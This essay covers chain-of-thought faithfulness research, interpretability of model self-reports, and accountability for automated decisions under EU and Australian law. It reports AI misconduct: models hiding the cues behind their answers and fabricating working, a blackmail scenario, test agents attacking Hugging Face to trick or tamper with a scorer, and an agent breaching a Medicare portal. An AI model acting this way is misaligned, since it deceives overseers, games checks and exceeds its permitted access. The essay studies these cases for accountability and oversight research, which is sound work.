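Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by a few worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A), and the models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too. In another, the user suggested an answer, and the models tended to agree. Across the biases they tested, accuracy on 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models justified the favoured answer on other grounds and hardly ever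 mentioned what had influenced it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

Newer "reasoning models" write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, by adding hints to questions. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. The share that did was often below a fifth. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises the range as 1 to 20 per cent.

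*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints, although models trained to think before answering generally did better. One of its methods was to ask pairs of questions that cannot both be answered yes. For example, someone could ask the benefit agent whether the family had good cause for missing the review and, in a fresh conversation, whether they lacked it. If it answers yes both times, with a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments is probably a rationalisation.

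*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 more recent models that anyone can download, the largest nearly a hundred times the size of the smallest. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and how developers had trained a model predicted its score better than its size did. Comparing these figures with those of Chen and colleagues would not show whether models have become more faithful, because the rate also depends on what the judge counts as acknowledging the hint. A judge who accepts "the professor says C, but let me check" will report a higher rate than one who doesn't.

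A model can also mention a hint in its chain of thought but leave it out of the answer that people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this divergence. The family would normally see only the letter, so even a faithful chain of thought wouldn't help them unless the office kept it and showed it to them.

Faithfulness alone is not enough for detecting misconduct. *Lie to Me* cites research showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors from its reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

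### Reasoning that does the work

A model can use a hint without mentioning it in its written steps, because the hint gives the answer away. Those steps should matter more when the model can't reach the answer without them.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's stated reasoning affects its answer. They cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model reaches the same answer with half of its reasoning removed, that half had little effect. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models could still get the right answer after such changes. But the results depended on the task as well as the model, so it is misleading to call a model faithful or unfaithful without naming the task.

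*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a more recent experiment, in which researchers corrupted individual steps in a model's chain of reasoning and measured how far its preference for its answer shifted. The effect disappeared 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain. The earlier steps therefore seem to have influenced the answer, while much of the later reasoning made no difference to it.

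This gives some support to researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who argued in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative despite the "unfaithfulness" that the hint studies found. The natural explanation is that a model can't easily leave out a calculation it can only do by writing it out.

Suppose the agent has to work out how much rent the family owe after fourteen months with three rent changes and several part payments. It probably needs to write down subtotals, and changing one would change the result. But it can read that a family missed an appointment and write "stop" without any intermediate steps. A paragraph about whether they had good cause may then have had no effect on the decision, although good cause is what the family most want explained.

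Training can make this worse. Developers often reward a reasoning model only for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that such training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. That isn't very surprising, since a model earns the same reward whether or not its written steps led it to the answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

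Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal computation. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these produced 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

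That is how schools teach addition, and the model has seen many such explanations. The researchers point out that it learned to explain sums by imitating this text, but learned to do them through whatever adjustments in training produced right answers, so its explanations need not match its method.

For the accountability argument, however, this failure is less serious than leaving out a surname. The model was right about the considerations that called for the answer, which were the two numbers and the request to add them. Its mistake was about how it did the sum, much as a tennis player might be wrong about how she moved her wrist.

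Another of the team's examples is closer to the case of the council's lawyer, who searched the file for a better reason. The model had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. In one version, the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, with 0.8 as the cosine. Internally, it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its written working to reach the new one. But when they gave the model a square root that it could compute, it did so and got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

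The team chose these examples with a fairly clear idea of what they might find, and their method captures only part of what happens in the model. It didn't show why the model adopted the user's answer. So the results don't show that anyone could inspect the benefit agent's internal workings and determine why it stopped a particular payment.

### Reports of planted thoughts

These cases show that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but not whether it can ever be accurate because it draws on the model's internal states. Conversation alone can't settle that, because a model trained on enough writing about minds could produce a convincing report without drawing on those states. To try to get around this problem, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal activity that goes with a known concept,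 added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check whether the model's report was correct.

According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and less sophisticated models did much worse. VentureBeat quotes Lindsey calling the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and adds that the models often made up details about their experiences.

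Lindsey was most interested in how a model notices an injected concept at all. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models and found that the models detected that something was wrong more reliably than they identified the concept. When they couldn't identify it, they tended to name something common and concrete, such as an apple. This is as if the official could tell that something odd had affected her decision, but named the first thing that came to mind when her manager asked what it was.

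In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which goes further in explaining why a model can report some things and not others. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged over a thousand texts so that each pattern would capture what the model is generally able to say, rather than what it is about to say in one text. They call these patterns, and combinations of a few of them, the J-space.

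When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for soccer was active in the model just before it answered. When they replaced this pattern with the one for rugby, the model named rugby. Across many such swaps, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

Those swaps used the word patterns themselves, which the researchers had chosen because they affect what a model says. So the researchers also split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part in the J-space, which accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part, scaled up to the same strength as the rest, succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the rest. Nearly all of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to contribute very little to what it can report.

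Processing that a model can't report may still guide what it does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

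If a surname influenced the benefit agent the way Spanish influenced this model's prose, the agent could leave the surname out of its explanation even if nothing had trained it to hide the influence. The agent is more likely to report a consideration that its decision depends on if that consideration is in the J-space. In another example, the model had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared although the word was nowhere in the text, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

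They also found an unstated consideration behind some good behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never resorts to blackmail. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. The model therefore looks a little like Kant's shopkeeper, who was fair as long as cheating was unprofitable. However, suppressing the patterns might have disturbed something else, and Anthropic says only that suspecting a test may have been part of why the model behaved well.

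Practice in giving reasons can change what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. When they removed the resulting patterns from the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubted that a duty to give reasons could improve a machine's decisions, because the duty works by putting pressure on a person. Gurnee and colleagues' result suggests that giving reasons can improve a model's behaviour through training, rather than through the fear an official has of having to explain herself.

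The technique mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may not find one like "missed the review without good cause." Its inventors call it imperfect and say it captures only part of the structure they are looking for. They ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4.5, one of their own company's older models.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Experimenters can rerun a model with one thing changed, but people investigating an incident may have only its records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent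 one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer, the program that marked the agents' tasks, rather than by stealing the answers. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, writes that the investigators looked for the agents' reasons in their chains of thought. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task.

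The investigators had evidence beyond these statements. Many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them, whereas a way to fool the scorer could have helped them all. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up this check, but much of the agents' behavior makes sense only if they believed it existed.

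METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled the investigators on purpose.

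The investigators also had no access to the model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't change one consideration and see whether it still joined in. Such a test would have helped them assess another possible explanation, that an agent joined because others asked it to and then wrote about the scorer because everyone else was writing about it. Agents received requests and assignments from other agents and may have taken them as instructions, and one researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR mentions a general inclination to help other agents among the reasons for joining, so both explanations may be partly right.

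### From an explanation to a reason

Ticking the attendance box shows whether the benefit agent would have acted differently if the family had attended, but that is only one condition of the modest test. If researchers found and altered the agent's internal representation of the missed appointment, they could also see whether it affects the decision.

It would still leave open whether the reason guided the decision or only triggered it, a difference the climber's shaking hand illustrates. Another Anthropic experiment suggests a way to find out. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space while asking about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to fit. Unlike a smoke detector's information about smoke, this representation was available for several different tasks. If altering the agent's representation of the missed appointment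 sensibly changed its decision, its letter and its plan to ring the family, it would be hard to call the missed appointment a mere trigger.

An unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that an agent acted for no reason, because an agent can act for a reason without being able to report it. By the modest test, at least, the dog digging for its bone does this, and people misreport their reasons too. Researchers in the hint studies can call an explanation unfaithful only because they have evidence that something else influenced the answer, and sometimes that influence could itself be a reason. A student who chose C because a professor recommended it would be acting on a fairly good reason, even if she then pretended to have worked out the answer herself.

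A faithful explanation doesn't prove that a system acted for a reason either. The council could add a line to the old attendance program that printed "We stopped your payment because the attendance box was empty" in each letter. The explanation would always be true, and more faithful than most of what language models write about themselves, but the program would be no closer to acting for a reason.

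Experiments are less useful for the demanding test, but the experimenter could check whether the agent can assess its evidence. She could add a note to the file saying that the clerk fills in the attendance boxes at random. An agent that can assess its evidence should then give the empty box less weight. It should do the same when she gives it a reason to distrust the box that it is unlikely to have met in training, such as a leaking roof that has washed the ticks off the page. She would have to judge this by what the agent decided, because it could write that it had disregarded the box and stop the payment anyway.

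## Which decisions may be left to machines, and who answers for them

Suppose the council lets its officials and its agent work side by side for a year, then asks three retired tribunal judges to review the files. Suppose the judges find that the officials wrongly stopped 8 payments in every 100 and the agent only 3. A family who didn't yet know what their file would contain would have good reason to choose the agent. But under step 5 of the accountability argument, the files should go to the officials, because only a decision-maker that is itself accountable should make a non-trivial decision.

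Someone who thinks reliable results are enough will say that this counts against step 5. One difficulty is that the judges had to decide which stoppages were wrong. They could check the monthly sums against a table, but for "good cause" they had only their own judgement. The agent's score therefore measures how often it agrees with people who can give reasons for their view, and the council will need such people again when new kinds of excuse turn up. So the council can't do without accountable people altogether, though it may still be right to let the agent decide.

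The three families whose payments the agent wrongly stopped pose a greater difficulty. Baum and colleagues imagine a job applicant, April, whom an automated hiring system ranks last because she is a Black woman. They compare her with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for what the system did, the two women are in the same moral position. This is hard to accept, because people built and used the system that harmed April. Even if the system's error rate is low, she could reasonably want somebody to admit the wrong, apologise and make amends.

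Baum and colleagues also argue that people take more care over decisions if others can blame them for the results. This is less persuasive when the machine already makes fewer mistakes than careful people do. Their argument from justice still applies, but they don't think it is always decisive. They would accept having nobody responsible in some cases if driverless cars proved clearly safer than human drivers and there was no time to hand over control, or if little was at stake, as when a streaming service recommends a film. So step 5 is more plausible as a presumption that good enough results can override. The right-reasons argument about weapons also supported no more than such a presumption.

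### Whether someone else can answer

Another way to resist step 5 is to say that the decision-maker needn't be accountable as long as somebody is. The main objection is that sometimes nobody can be, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can know and control how it will behave. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps changing its behaviour by learning, neither can predict it well enough to be fairly held responsible.

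Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). In his example, which The Gradient quotes, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose badly, and the more it decides for itself, the less responsible they are for its choices. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target. Sparrow thinks we can't punish the aircraft either, because it can't suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because the ethics of war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths.

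Baum and colleagues doubt that looking further back for someone to blame will always help. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, we might blame the company that built it, the one that supplied its sensors or the one that ran it. We would then have to find a person within that company who was responsible, and perhaps nobody there could have foreseen the accident. The developers of April's hiring system may have built the least biased system anyone could build, in which case it is hard to say what they did wrong.

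However, Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, and the benefit office is a weak example of one. The council can't foresee which families its agent will treat unfairly, but it knows there will be some, and it chose to let the agent stop payments without asking anyone. It is fully accountable for that choice but has more trouble answering for stopping this family's payments. If the family ask why a sick child wasn't good cause, the council can describe the agent and its record, but nobody there has considered the question.

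An official could still read the file, hear about the hospital and decide again for her own reasons, much as an American agency can under the Chenery rule. The family would then have someone accountable for the decision that stands. So an accountable decision-maker needn't make every non-trivial decision initially, but one must be ready to take the decision over before it does irreversible harm.

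### How weighty is too weighty

A decision is non-trivial only if it both matters to someone and calls for judgement, so step 5 doesn't apply to a car's airbag. Software decides within a fraction of a second whether to inflate it, and a life may depend on this, but the decision takes no judgement because it depends only on whether the crash is severe enough.

How easily someone can reverse the decision also matters. The council can refund three months of benefit, but it can't give the family back their flat once the landlord has let it to somebody else. If the agent's decisions took effect after thirty days, and any family who rang in that time could have an official decide instead, the case for using the agent would be stronger, even though it would be no more accurate. A family may lose their home if the agent wrongly stops a payment, whereas the council only loses some money if the agent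 wrongly continues one. The council could therefore let the agent approve payments alone and send every proposed stoppage to a person.

Another consideration is whether the people affected have a right to a justification. When a good school has more applicants than places, the authorities sometimes hold a lottery. The result matters a great deal and may be irreversible once term has started. But parents can only ask for a justification of the lottery itself, because there is no reason why one child won and another lost. A machine can therefore run it. The benefit rules, by contrast, make the payment depend on whether the family had good cause, so the family can demand to know why someone thought they had none.

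For these reasons, the benefit office could let software calculate the monthly sums, and probably approve payments too, but not make the final decision that a family had no good cause. The office would still have to decide how far a machine may be involved in that decision.

### Advice with reasons attached

Baum and colleagues would have a person make the decision, with the machine only advising. In April's case, that person would be Herbert, a human resources manager, so that April could blame him if he turned her down because of her race and gender.

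They think he must be present and also in a position to know what he is doing. If the system gives him only a ranking, he is like the judge who relied on a program's estimate without understanding it. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her.

The person hiring most needs an explanation when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he thinks April is a strong candidate and the system ranks her last. With only a ranking, he must either trust it or ignore it. If the system shows that it marked her down for a two-year gap in her employment, he can consider whether the gap matters, and he may know that she spent those years caring for her father. Baum and colleagues point out that a system and a person may each have information the other lacks, and that people could see that a recommendation is terrible only by combining the two.

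Graff calls this kind of explanation misleading because he denies that AI systems have motivating reasons. In practice, the danger is that Herbert will treat the ranking as a colleague's considered opinion. But much of the proposal holds even if Graff is right. Herbert needs to know that the gap lowered April's ranking and to judge whether the gap counts against her. He can do both without supposing that the system acted for a reason.

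But he does need the explanation to be accurate. If April's race lowered her ranking and the explanation mentions only the gap, it will reassure him when he ought to be suspicious. The studies of hints in language models found omissions of this kind, so he can't rely on the explanation alone.

The person who approves a machine's recommendations also needs time to check them. If an official at the benefit office has to review 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each and will probably approve most of them without opening the file. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. By Baum and colleagues' standard, the official may not be fully responsible for these approvals, because she isn't in a position to know what she is approving. The council would need to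 give her fewer files, perhaps only those where the machine recommends stopping a benefit.

### Systems that track human reasons

Another approach tries to keep people in control without asking them to approve each decision. "Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. As Veluwenkamp explains, a person who can stop a machine but can't tell when she ought to doesn't have such control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it:

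- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using it has the abilities that her role requires, and is aware of that role and of her own responsibility.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous. Other writers apply it to people's intentions and plans. For example, a car that turns right might be tracking the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, or her wish to be rested for work. But people's intentions can conflict with the reasons they have, so Veluwenkamp thinks systems should track normative reasons rather than motivating ones.

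Suppose the manager in the benefit office is under pressure to cut spending and wants to stop payments on any pretext. An agent that tracked her motives would stop them, while one that tracked normative reasons would take account of the child's illness, whether or not she wanted it to.

Veluwenkamp appeals to theories of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. Under these theories, a manipulated person who acts on her own beliefs and desires is not in control if she fails to recognise good reasons to act differently. This is a good argument against tracking motives alone. But if the agent refused to stop payments that the manager wanted stopped, it would be strange to say the agent was under *her* control, even if it was doing exactly what she ought to have wanted.

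He also argues that the approach assumes different people have different reasons. The family's aunt has reason to help them before she helps strangers, while an official has reason not to favour anyone. In the benefit office, the system should presumably track the official's reasons rather than the aunt's. But many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think everyone ultimately has the same reasons. If they are right, a system that tracked one person's reasons would track everybody's, so tracking couldn't help show who is responsible for what the system does.

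Kozlovski raises the further problem that reasons don't always favour one option over the others. Suppose another family missed their review because of a funeral, but had also ignored two letters and a phone call. Two fair-minded officials might weigh all the considerations and disagree without either making a mistake. An agent could track all of these considerations and still have to settle the case in some other way, for example by an accident of its training or by sampling. Nobody's reasons would then explain why it stopped the payment.

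An official would also have to go beyond the reasons, but she could take responsibility for doing so, for instance by telling the family that she had decided to give them the benefit of the doubt. The council could do something similar in advance by adopting a rule that payments continue in doubtful cases. It would then have a reason to give these families, though the agent would still have to recognise which cases are doubtful.

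### The people who delegate

Porter (2021) argues in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* that people who delegate to a machine remain responsible even for harm they did not foresee. In one of Porter's examples, a care home manager introduces robots that adapt to each resident's preferences when helping them to stand. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

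Porter accepts that no one in such a case has the control and knowledge that responsibility usually requires. But David handed the task to the robot, and other people had designed and approved it for that task. Porter thinks this is enough to make the harm attributable to all of them, so that others can assess them morally for it. Whether they deserve blame is a separate question. They do if they were negligent, or if they both left moral values out of their assessment of the risk and had no purpose good enough to justify imposing it on people like Tom.

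In the benefit case, the manager who put the agent to work would be responsible, along with the people who designed, limited and approved it. If they wanted to clear a backlog so that families got their money sooner, and made it easy to reach an official, they might not deserve blame for what happened to this family, but they would still have to answer for it. If they wanted to save money by stopping more payments, they would deserve blame even though none of them had heard of the family.

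This is the most convincing reply to the responsibility gap, because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the particular harm. But it doesn't give the family everything they are asking for. The manager can explain why she let a program decide, but this doesn't explain why the child's illness didn't count. For that, the family would still need an official to reconsider the case.

### Blaming the agent

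If a machine makes the decision, the family could blame the machine. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that there is some reason to do this, though other reasons may outweigh it. They argue that blame has several useful effects, and that we have some reason to extend it to a new kind of target if it still has enough of those effects there. Their argument doesn't rely on the claim that machines deserve blame. They have in mind systems that represent how things are, have something like goals, and act accordingly.

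They do not rely on blame to make the guilty suffer, because they doubt that such suffering is good in itself and can't see how blame would harm a machine that feels nothing. Changing future behaviour is more promising, but if the family send the agent an angry message, it may apologise at length and then treat the next family in exactly the same way. For the blame to have any effect, somebody would have to store the complaint, change the agent's instructions or train it again. The Gradient suggests building machines with "machine guilt", a state that would represent an act as wrong, register how serious it was, and cause the machine to revise its later choices. Unless the agent has something like this, the people who maintain it will have to correct it, which they could do without anyone blaming it.

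In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that a robot that reliably followed moral rules could be a morally responsible agent. In one of her examples, a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match in a bar. His friend's resentment makes breaking the promise unpleasant, so he is less likely to do it again. He doesn't learn the moral reason for going from the resentment, because he already knew that he had promised. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly shapes only behaviour, and that people count as responsible if they can reliably behave as others expect, whatever their reasons.

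Her own example seems to count against this. The friend would feel differently if the man had broken the same promise because his daughter was in hospital. Gogoshin could reply that people see only each other's behaviour and often guess wrongly about motives. They do, but they also make an effort to find out, as the Supreme Court did in the census case. A practice can be about people's reasons even if those taking part often get the reasons wrong.

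Blaming machines may also distract people from those who use them. The Gradient describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie scored people in a game of finding objects. However many they found, it insisted that they had found only five, which was too few to win. Afterwards, 65 per cent of them thought the robot was at least somewhat accountable, although none thought this of a vending machine. A council might similarly be content for angry claimants to blame its agent instead of the council itself.

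Sanctions have a similar problem. Altehenger and Menges quote a proposal by the philosopher Christian List that AI systems should be backed by assets or insurance so that fines and compensation can be paid. This could help the family a great deal, because they would receive compensation without having to prove who was at fault. But in the terms used here, it would provide liability rather than accountability.

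### What European law requires

The law has mostly set aside whether machines can act for reasons and placed duties on the organisations that use them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that people have a right not to be subject to such decisions unless an exception applies. The exceptions are for decisions that have the person's explicit consent, are necessary for a contract, or are authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

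This seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having someone approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an automated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The official who approves a file every two minutes might therefore not be enough to take the agent's decisions outside Article 22, though the case was about scores that one company supplies to another.

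In February 2025, the same court ruled on what people can ask to know about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had automatically assessed her credit as too poor. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, says that the customer must be given an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the judgment as requiring "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

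If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must refer the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

The words "actually applied" rule out explanations like the one the council's lawyer gave when he searched the file for a better reason. In this respect the judgment resembles step 2 of the accountability argument. But the judgment doesn't require that anything acted for a reason. The program that checks the attendance box could easily meet its standard, because the office could tell the family exactly what the program checked and what would have changed the result.

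Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including some that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the people affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could apply when an official follows the agent's advice.

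It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026 and that the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the new date for systems that control access to essential services as 2 December 2027. One could argue that the right already exists, or that it has nothing to apply to until then.

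The council might have even longer. The amended text gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems comply with the Act if the systems were in use before the classification rules apply. A family who lost their benefit this autumn would be safer relying on the GDPR.

### A letter without a decision

An Australian court considered whether a computer-generated letter expressed a decision. In 2014, the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer called Pintarich that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January. He paid on time, but the office later told him he still owed a large amount of interest. The official responsible had entered some details into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template. He had not checked the letter before it went out and had not decided to waive the interest.

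In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one against the taxpayer. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter appeared to express a decision to waive the interest, but there had been no such mental process, so there was no decision.

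Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change because automated systems were already making complex decisions without any human mental process. He also worried that if an authority could disown a letter by showing that nobody had thought about it, people could never be sure whether they could rely on official letters.

The majority's view is reasonable if the law is meant to ensure that someone exercises judgement before the state gives up money. But it puts the cost of the official's carelessness on the person who believed his letter. It could also leave the family with nothing to appeal against when the benefit office stops their payment, because if nobody considered their file, the letter might not be a decision either. They could reply, though, that without a decision the office had no authority to stop paying them.

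Some Australian laws, including social security law, avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the decision of the official in charge. This makes someone answerable for the decision, as Porter would want, but it doesn't mean that the official considered the case.

Pressure for wider reform grew after Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated income calculations to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, often wrongly. In 2023, a royal commission on the scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024. An amendment to the Privacy Act that takes effect on 10 December 2026 will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make or help make. This will tell people that a program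 may be involved, but it doesn't settle whether a letter counts as a decision if no one thought about it.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, one of its agents got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed statistics that were not public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model was searching for answers and did not access any personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it sent an email to a publicly listed address. An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about the breach on 6 October.

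Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began by apologising, and gave more than one reason for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical people. Both reasons may be true, and the committee could ask which mattered more. He also said the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood what had happened.

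Kwon could therefore give the reasons people at OpenAI had acted on, and say that those reasons weren't good enough. He couldn't do the same for the agent. Its search for answers helps explain what it did, but leaves open whether the agent had any reason for going through a barrier when nobody had told it to. The committee didn't need to settle this to hold OpenAI to account, because the company had chosen to train and test the agent with access to the outside world.

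The hearing did not settle what consequences OpenAI would face. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The government is considering whether the incident broke Australian law and whether to introduce a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would support. Sam Altman, who runs the company, declined to attend, so the committee questioned someone less senior.

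Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. Without the email, Australia's parliament would have had the right to an explanation but would not have known there was anything to ask about.
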